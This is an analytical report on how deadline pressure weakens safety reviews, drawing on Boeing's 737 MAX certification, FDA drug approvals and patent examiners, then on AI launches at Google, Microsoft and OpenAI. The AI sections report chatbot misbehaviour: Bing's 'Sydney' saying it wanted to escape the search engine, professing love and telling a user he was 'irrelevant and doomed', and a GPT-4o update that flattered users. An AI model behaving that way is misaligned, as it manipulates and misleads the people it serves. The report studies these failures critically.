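In 2015 a reviewer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness. During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabilizer. A reviewer raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might gradually end up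 with the stabilizer far out of position. This is a clear example of a rationalised warning, because the colleague described the danger while dismissing it. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots fought it.

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that this alert did not work on most of the fleet, because the software had tied it to an optional display. A reviewer agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce another version of the plane. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work because it was part of the approved design.

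Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, wrote to the head of the 737 program in June 2018 that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He said schedule pressure was harming quality control and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane. They met five weeks later. By Pierson's account, he said the military would stop production over such problems, and the program head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson's concern was manufacturing, while the main fault in both crashes was the design of MCAS, so his account is better evidence of how Boeing treated bad news than of why the planes crashed.

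In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. As with Challenger, officials wanted proof of danger before they would halt flights.

In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. The comparison is rough, because other airlines also bought the plane on the promise of cheap training. Still, the gap suggests that Boeing's managers, like NASA's, thought a disaster very unlikely. Normalization of deviance fits this case less exactly, because Boeing's engineers identified the hazard before the plane entered service.

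### The case for delegated review

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. An internal FAA review reached the same conclusion in a February 2019 draft, though it questioned the assumptions about how pilots would react. The House Committee argued that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were at fault. This seems right, and if so, better enforcement of the old rules might not have prevented the crashes.

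Others blamed the airlines, and Lion Air's maintenance and record-keeping clearly mattered. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and investigators found that photographs offered as proof of the repair showed a different plane. On the next flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely, but Boeing could not reasonably depend on a spare pilot recognising the fault. The crew did not record what they had done, so the pilots who died the next day lacked that information.

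The best argument for delegation is that the people who build an aircraft are often those who know it best, and the FAA may delegate only to organisations with proven competence. Some of the MAX evidence supports this, because Boeing's reviewers asked the right questions about MCAS, while the FAA did not analyse the system in detail until after the Lion Air crash. Barkett and colleagues observe that expertise in advanced AI also accumulates inside the companies that develop it.

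Returning all the work to government staff would not guarantee independence either. FAA managers have overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of responding employees believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. On the MAX, Boeing had the necessary expertise, but its reviewers also needed enough independence to take their doubts to the FAA.

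### The 2020 law and its results

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which directed the FAA to require manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards, with a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. The FAA also had to pay more attention to how designs depend on human reactions. The Act let delegation continue but required the FAA to appoint an expert panel to examine companies with delegated powers. Boeing moved the management of its reviewers away from its design engineers in 2021 and gave the reviewers an ombudsperson in 2022.

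The law's early results were poor. Before it passed, 44% of reviewers in Boeing's 2019 survey had reported undue pressure. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that 35% of employees in a 2021 FAA survey raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Ian Won, the acting head of the FAA office overseeing Boeing, wrote that the company's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* described a later Boeing survey in which 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had grown worse. Those answers show the direction of change but don't measure how much pressure remained.

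After more than 250 interviews, the expert panel concluded in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. Some reviewers still answered to their old supervisors in practice. Managers who set an employee's salary might also investigate that employee's safety report, and many staff doubted that the company's anonymous reporting system was really anonymous. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. Some employees said they had missed an expected raise after voicing concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

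Production pressure also persisted. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight. In a Boeing survey of about 2,100 workers that May, fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said their team maintained its standards despite schedule pressure, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA still had difficulty handling allegations of undue pressure and had no criteria for returning powers it had taken from Boeing, such as issuing the airworthiness certificates that declare individual planes fit to fly (DOT OIG, 2024).

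The FAA has relaxed its control of Boeing since 2022, when it renewed the company's delegation for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted and required that reviewers be free from management interference, according to Aviacionaldia (2025). In June 2025 it renewed the delegation for another three years after seeing "improvements in most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). That September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, and in July 2026 it extended this to all new 737 MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026).

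Boeing's reviewers can probably speak more freely than they could in 2016, but the panel's findings suggest that in 2024 doing so could still harm their careers. Boeing also still pays them, and an experiment with auditors in Gujarat suggests that who pays a reviewer matters. The FAA based its 2026 decision on eight months of data showing consistent production quality, but the MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. Production data also cannot show whether a reviewer who doubts a design would tell the FAA.

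## Drug and patent reviews under deadlines

The Challenger and 737 MAX inquiries could not show that a slower review would have led to a better decision, because nobody can repeat either decision with more time. To test whether more time helps, researchers need many similar decisions made under different amounts of time pressure. The US drug regulator and patent office keep records of such decisions.

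### Drug approvals before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. For two decades it had no deadline, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA would review nine out of ten applications by a target date. The target for a standard drug was 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. The target was six months for a "priority" drug, one that had no satisfactory alternative or significantly improved on existing treatments. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

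The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. But once a drug had missed its date, its review could no longer count towards the target, so the FDA had much less reason to hurry.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It counted a withdrawal from the market or a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, as a sign of a severe safety problem. It found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

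The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too, and he put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The correction lowered the ratio of the two groups' odds, called the odds ratio, from about 5.3 to about 3.4.

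These percentages come from about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the rush caused the whole difference, it accounts for about nine dangerous or badly labelled drugs in 13 years. If three of the drugs in the first group belonged in the second, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test, so disputes over individual drugs could change the result.

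A follow-up covering more years, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Among priority drugs still awaiting a decision, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and then about twelve times less likely in the eighth. There was no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, and it moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadline.

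They then compared safety records for 337 drugs, counting a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the two months before its review deadline. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. Near-deadline drugs had an odds ratio of 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

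### Rushed reviews or difficult drugs?

A drug that the FDA approves in the tenth month has had a longer review than one it approves in the seventh, so comparing the two can't show that shorter reviews are worse. If the deadline did harm, it did so by rushing the final stage of the review.

In 2003 FDA staff told the government's inspector general that they lacked time to debate applications, and inspectors worried that review deadlines encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients should not take the drug, so a careless label can make an acceptable drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often about drugs with deadlines than about drugs without them. It may have consulted them least about drugs approved close to their deadlines, but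 only one of two statistical models gave a significant result.

The main rival explanation is that easy drugs get through early and difficult ones take until the deadline. A drug with worrying trial results would then have both a late approval and a bad safety record, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved in other months, and with drugs that had taken equally long to approve before the law existed. The link held in both comparisons. But a reviewer may have doubts about a drug that the data don't capture, and they acknowledged that no such study can exclude this.

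In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, or other factors that could explain both the timing and the safety problems. After cleaning the data and adding those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study in 2008, was defending his agency's record, but some of the FDA's earlier corrections had been right. Both sides' results are fragile because the data include so few withdrawals.

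### The December surge

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied deadlines that no law sets. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

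Cohen and colleagues found no formal year-end quota at any of these regulators, and the FDA's accounting year ends in September. They concluded that officials were finishing pending work before a break. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. The effect was stronger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December and then unusually many.

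The difficult-drug explanation fits this evidence less well. December's drugs were no more novel than others, and they had not spent longer under review. US applications also did not bunch in particular months, as they would have if companies were timing them to get a lenient December decision. One weakness of the evidence is that popular drugs attract more reports of harm simply because more people take them. Regulators also chose which drugs to finish reviewing in December, so the comparison is not a true experiment.

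Hurried officials could in principle make more wrong refusals as well as more wrong approvals. Cohen and colleagues suggest that they lean towards approval because everyone can see how many drugs a regulator approves each year, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also tend to press for approval.

Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, a figure they describe as back-of-the-envelope. They could not measure how many patients the same drugs had helped. They noted that laxer reviews could do good on balance if regulators are usually too cautious, although that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just in December.

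### What patients gain from speed

Slow reviews also harm patients, who go without treatments that work. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. They deliberately set the loss high by assuming that the law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

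Philipson and colleagues used drug sales, rather than a count of patients who lived longer, to estimate the gain. They valued earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion and converted that into life-years. Their figures imply a rate of $100,000 per life-year, so the total appears to include the $7 billion to $11 billion that drug companies gained. At the same rate, the consumers' gain of $7 billion to $20 billion equals 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. That is still more than the highest estimate of the loss, although the loss leaves out people harmed by drugs that stayed on sale and later received a warning.

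So the law probably did more good than harm, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it may have. But this doesn't show whether the deadlines themselves made decisions worse, because the law also brought in money. The FDA's drug centre had more than twice as many staff in 2005 as in 1981, and extra reviewers can shorten a review without making it less thorough. Approvals also bunch just before a deadline, which is a separate effect that the FDA could try to reduce without returning to 33-month reviews.

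### Patent examiners with half the time

The patent office provides better evidence on the effect of review time, because it gives different examiners different amounts of time for the same work. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions, writing to the applicant and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to refuse it must grant it.

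Each promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study 1.4 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so that consistently lenient examiners would not distort the result. Within each technical field, supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so senior examiners should not be getting easier cases.

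The table shows the hours allotted to an application in artificial intelligence, one of the fields given the most time. The other columns cover all fields and show the change, in percentage points, from the same examiner's results at grade 7.

| Grade | Hours allowed | Change in grant rate | Change in grant rate, allowing for years of experience | Change in share of patents renewed after four years |
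|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| 12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| 13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 | −8.0 |
| 13, with power to sign first decisions | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 | −15.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 | −21.7 |

Examiners granted about 68% of the applications, so even the smaller estimate of 10.8 points is a large effect. Frakes and Wasserman calculated that if every examiner had as much time as one at grade 7, the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

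Examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion, then eventually drifted down while they stayed at the same grade. At grade 14, where many stay for years, the rate ended up about 7 percentage points below its level just after promotion. Promotion changes other things besides time, and examiners might become more lenient as they grow more experienced or comfortable in the job, but that alone would not explain why the rate repeatedly rose and fell. A plausible explanation is that examiners gradually learn to find good grounds for refusal, and a promotion then takes away some of the time they need to do it.

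A more serious objection is that senior examiners have less supervision. At the last two steps in the table, they gain the power to sign decisions without a superior's approval. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, when formal supervision stayed the same, although supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks.

The types of refusal that declined suggest that examiners were short of time rather than merely careless. Refusals for obviousness fell the most. They take longer than other refusals because an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together. Refusals on the ground that an invention was useless or not the kind of thing anyone can patent did not fall. Carelessness alone would give examiners no particular reason to cut back on the slowest work.

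### Were the extra patents bad ones?

Frakes and Wasserman could not check directly whether the additional patents were invalid, so they looked at whether owners paid to keep their patents in force and how often later patents cited them. If the average on these measures falls as examiners grant more patents, the additional patents are probably worse than the rest.

The share of patents that owners renewed after four years was 21.7 percentage points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7, and the share renewed after eight years was about 42 points lower. The extra patents can't explain all of the eight-year drop. They make up only about a quarter of a grade 14 examiner's grants, so even if owners had abandoned every one, the renewal rate would have fallen by at most about 26 points. Examiners with less time may also allow weaker versions of patents they would have granted anyway. If they don't,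 the estimate must include the effect of something besides time.

The citation results are less consistent. Citations rose over the first promotions and then fell, ending at a level not reliably different from that at grade 7. Renewal also reflects commercial value, so an owner may drop a valid patent because the product failed. The evidence that less time leads to more approvals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the extra approvals are mistakes.

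Frakes and Wasserman have since argued for giving examiners more time, especially at the higher grades, in a 2023 proposal for the Hamilton Project. Not everyone thinks more time would be worth the expense. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) quoted a critic who thought it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000 and who blamed the procedures for challenging patents. Frakes and Wasserman accept that experienced examiners can work faster and that the office has to get through its applications, but they doubt that promotion makes an examiner nearly twice as fast.

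### How far this applies to AI testing

Time pressure seems to have changed government reviewers' decisions, even though they do not earn more when a drug sells well or an inventor gets a patent. AI companies' own testers may face both the same time pressure and a commercial reason to approve a model, so the effect on them could well be larger.

Who bears the burden of proof should also affect what happens when time runs out. A patent examiner who has no case for refusing an application has to approve it. An AI company that releases a model unless testers find a danger follows the same rule in practice, so less testing will mean more releases. If the company instead requires evidence of safety, unfinished tests should delay the release. The FDA's experience suggests that requiring evidence is not enough by itself, because approvals still bunched before deadlines and holidays even though drug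 companies have to supply evidence before they can sell anything.

The drug results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI because drug trials are already complete when the FDA starts its review. By then, a company has usually spent five to ten years testing the drug in thousands of people, and the application can run to 100,000 pages. A deadline limits how long officials have to study that evidence. AI companies produce much of their evidence during the release review, on a nearly finished model. If they shorten the review, they may have less evidence as well as less time to interpret it, which is relevant to the testing windows at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Faster automated tests can make up for some of the lost time.

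Delay also has different consequences for drugs and AI models. A patient waiting for a priority drug may have no other treatment, but someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. A few weeks' delay will therefore often harm the public less than it harms the company, though a model that could find dangerous software flaws or speed up medical research would be an exception. Mistakes may also be easier to reverse with AI models. A company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers within hours of discovering a problem, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

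Nobody could yet repeat the drug study with AI models. Even with 314 drugs, the result depended on a handful of cases, and the leading AI companies have released far fewer models, whose abilities differ. Researchers would also need to know when testing began and ended and what launch date the company had planned.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies that would not require longer reviews overall. A regulator could spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or it could send some of the drugs it approves in a busy period to a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. Similarly, if testers had to meet a fixed launch date, an AI company could limit the model's release at first and repeat the most important tests before making it widely available.

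## Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT, 2023

When Google and Microsoft released AI chatbots in early 2023, both limited access at first, but people had already reported serious faults in the chatbots during testing. Both companies had spent years building review processes. At Google, the head of a review team reportedly overruled her staff, who had judged the chatbot Bard unready. Microsoft had let users in India try an early version of GPT-4 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, the model's developer. Much more capable models have since replaced both chatbots, but in 2025 critics accused Google of again releasing a model before publishing the safety evidence.

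### Google declares an emergency

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had done much of the research behind it but had not yet put a similar product on sale. Employees attributed the delay partly to ethical caution, and one recalled that even Google's engineers had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". This account comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and information from 18 current and former workers.

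Google's search business seemed at risk. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) predicted in January that whatever restraint Google and Meta had shown could erode, much as the race model would suggest for close rivals. Google gave a team 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor, according to Quartz's summary of interviews by Wired. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of the chatbot, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

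Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also changed how much risk they would accept. The leaders reportedly thought the public would forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, met the responsible innovation group, which checked products against Google's AI principles. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai suggested that for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%.

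Lowering the standard from 99% to between 80% and 85% would allow a shortfall 15 to 20 times as large. We can't tell how much harm that would do without knowing how Google calculated the scores, and Gennai was suggesting a compromise rather than announcing a rule. But she suggested it because of the schedule, not because anyone had found the old standard too strict.

Google's AI ethics reviewers were in a weak position. The company had forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over research. It then promised to double the team, but the responsible AI group lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as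 biometrics and children. Workers also said managers had told safety staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

### How Bard's risk assessment reached the decision-makers

Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before its launch. In screenshots that Bloomberg saw, one called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February someone posted in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

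Employees raised the alarm in writing, but it is less clear how often Bard gave dangerous answers, because satisfied staff had less reason to post. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The formal risk assessment is harder to reconstruct because the main account comes from people Bloomberg did not name. According to them, members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation in which they judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them in March. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

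Gennai said on the record that the decision was not hers alone. After receiving the evaluation, she "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. She said the group decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch, and that Google would continue training the model, strengthen its guardrails and add disclaimers.

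Both accounts could be true. Adding risks to the list doesn't look like an attempt to play down the danger. But the reviewers had also concluded that Bard was not ready, and Gennai did not say whether she passed that conclusion on. If she left it out, the senior leaders saw the risks but not the reviewers' conclusion. Similarly, Thiokol's analysis of the O-rings no longer included its warning about temperature when it reached NASA's top-level review.

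Even if the leaders saw everything, several of them were responsible for Google's products and business, and the reviewers had no authority to stop Bard. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone had to show Bard was safe before it could go ahead.

There is a reasonable case for what the leaders did, because a limited launch exposes fewer people to a faulty product and lets a company find problems that its own staff would miss. Some employees believed that new technology should reach the public as soon as possible so that feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a former manager on Google's chatbot projects, saw "some positive changes" from the code red. But the reviewers had objected that Bard could hurt people, and a disclaimer does little to protect a diver who believes its answer. A good response to the reviewers would have been evidence that the new guardrails stopped the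 dangerous advice, but Gennai cited none in the statement that Bloomberg quoted.

### Microsoft was already in a hurry

The pressure at Microsoft seems to have started before ChatGPT's success. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and planned to build OpenAI's models into many products. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product staff apply the company's AI principles, and had recently begun looking for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology. The team had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

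John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team at a meeting after the cut that company leaders wanted everyone to move swiftly. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to take up OpenAI's latest models was "very very high". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quoted him from a recording of the meeting. His remarks passed the urgency of Microsoft's leaders on to the staff whose job was to look for risks.

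Microsoft laid off the rest of the team by March 2023. It said that people within its product teams were now accountable for applying its principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI still set. Fortune (2023) pointed out that job cuts were widespread at large technology companies at the time, so the layoffs alone don't show that Microsoft wanted less scrutiny. Moving the work into product teams could bring it closer to the decisions, but it could also leave reviewers answering to the managers who set the launch date, the same problem Boeing's reviewers had.

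Microsoft launched its new Bing search engine in February 2023 with a chatbot that Microsoft (2023) later said ran partly on GPT-4. Only a limited set of users had access at first. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the possible harms before the release, according to Semafor. OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch, according to Business Standard's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

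The chatbot soon alarmed its users. In a long exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft responded by limiting the chatbot's conversations. In a blog post of 15 February, the company had admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using Bing for "social entertainment" (Popular Science, *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*).

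Microsoft had received a similar complaint nearly three months earlier. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, posted on the company's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found they resembled the ones Roose and others received. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

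Microsoft missed this warning but may not have rationalised it away, because it isn't known whether anyone responsible for the launch read the post. A single complaint on a support forum is easy to overlook. But companies run public tests to collect such complaints, so Microsoft needed a way to get them to the people reviewing the next version.

### The test in India and the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a process that should have covered such tests. In 2021 they established procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before their first release or before either company built them into a product. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, which included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 policy document and wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including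 GPT-4.

That statement can be true even though an early version of GPT-4 reached users first. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased model in Bing in India before the board had approved it. The public learned of this slowly:

| Date | What the companies or their critics said |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft said its chatbot tests in India had used "earlier models" |
| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it |
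| By August 2024 | Microsoft had reversed its denial and admitted the test |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker published further details from inside OpenAI |

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. At the time, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated Kokotajlo's claim as weak. It was the only specific complaint he made in the New York Times article, it concerned what "some employees believed", and Microsoft had contradicted it.

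Microsoft changed its account after Kokotajlo and journalists pressed the matter, according to a letter from two members of the US Congress to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which relied on the New York Times (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article of 2026, but the letter shows that it came at least 20 months earlier. The reversal is a reason not to dismiss an employee's allegation just because the company has denied it. It does not show that Shaw lied, since a spokesman may have had the wrong information.

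Microsoft's 2023 statement about "earlier models" is harder to judge. The company may have tested several models in India, and Gupta may have been talking to an older one, so his complaint can't show how GPT-4 behaved there.

According to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released the model in India without a required safety review. As one director, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the record that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

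What Altman knew is less certain. According to Madhyamam's summary of the same article, OpenAI had advised against the test, but nobody told its leadership when Microsoft went ahead. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Altman may have withheld the news from the directors, or he may not have known about the test when he briefed them. Either way, a director learned of this breach of the joint safety rules only because an employee happened to tell her.

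The breach more likely came from Microsoft's wish to use its early access to OpenAI's models to challenge Google in search than from ChatGPT's success. Microsoft was already testing Sydney in India a week before ChatGPT came out, and Montgomery's team had already been cut. The safety board also relied on Microsoft choosing to wait for its approval, even when it was in a hurry. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's technology on its own cloud service, so it may have been able to start a test without anyone at OpenAI releasing anything.

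Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every time a product had bypassed its safety procedures, and to say who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. These are useful questions for any shared review. The Indian test does not seem to have caused serious harm, but nobody could have known that beforehand, because Microsoft skipped the review, which was partly meant to find out what the model could do.

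### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Google faced a new complaint two years after Bard, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI companies. One pledge was to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations, except for information that would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive.

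Fortune (2025) asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute for testing, but Google's spokesperson did not answer. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked important results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons.

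Fortune reported that Bankston considered two explanations. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, which would mean it had shortened its release review. Or it might have finished testing but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had access. That would be a smaller fault, because Google would only have delayed telling the public. The late model card fits either explanation, because it doesn't show when Google obtained the results.

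Google was calling the model a "preview" at the time, but it had made the preview publicly available, so strangers could already use any dangerous ability the model had. Like "experiment" in 2023, the label can describe a real limit on access, and a company may reasonably publish less about a trial that few people can join. But a company needs to publish its safety evidence when the public can first use a model, whatever it calls that stage.

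In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised and published the letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Briefly, *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*). The part of the Seoul pledge that Fortune quoted set no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the pledge even though it published the model card three weeks late. That reading would make the pledge nearly useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model in those three weeks.

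In 2026 Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Launch Review forum are more formal than the largely voluntary ethics reviews that employees described in 2023. Senior people at Google still make the launch decision, as they did with Bard. The framework would also have done little about Bard's worst answers, because its thresholds are meant to catch models with dangerous capabilities. Bard gave dangerous advice on flying and diving because it was not capable enough.

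## GPT-4o at OpenAI, 2024 and 2025

Outsiders could not tell from Google's late model card whether the company had cut its tests short, but OpenAI employees told reporters about their own deadline. In spring 2024, they said, they squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk on a new model, GPT-4o, into about a week so that OpenAI could keep its launch date. A year later, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the company trusted its good test results instead.

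### One week before the launch

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound, and OpenAI planned to put it into ChatGPT in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had adopted the year before. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date.

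OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

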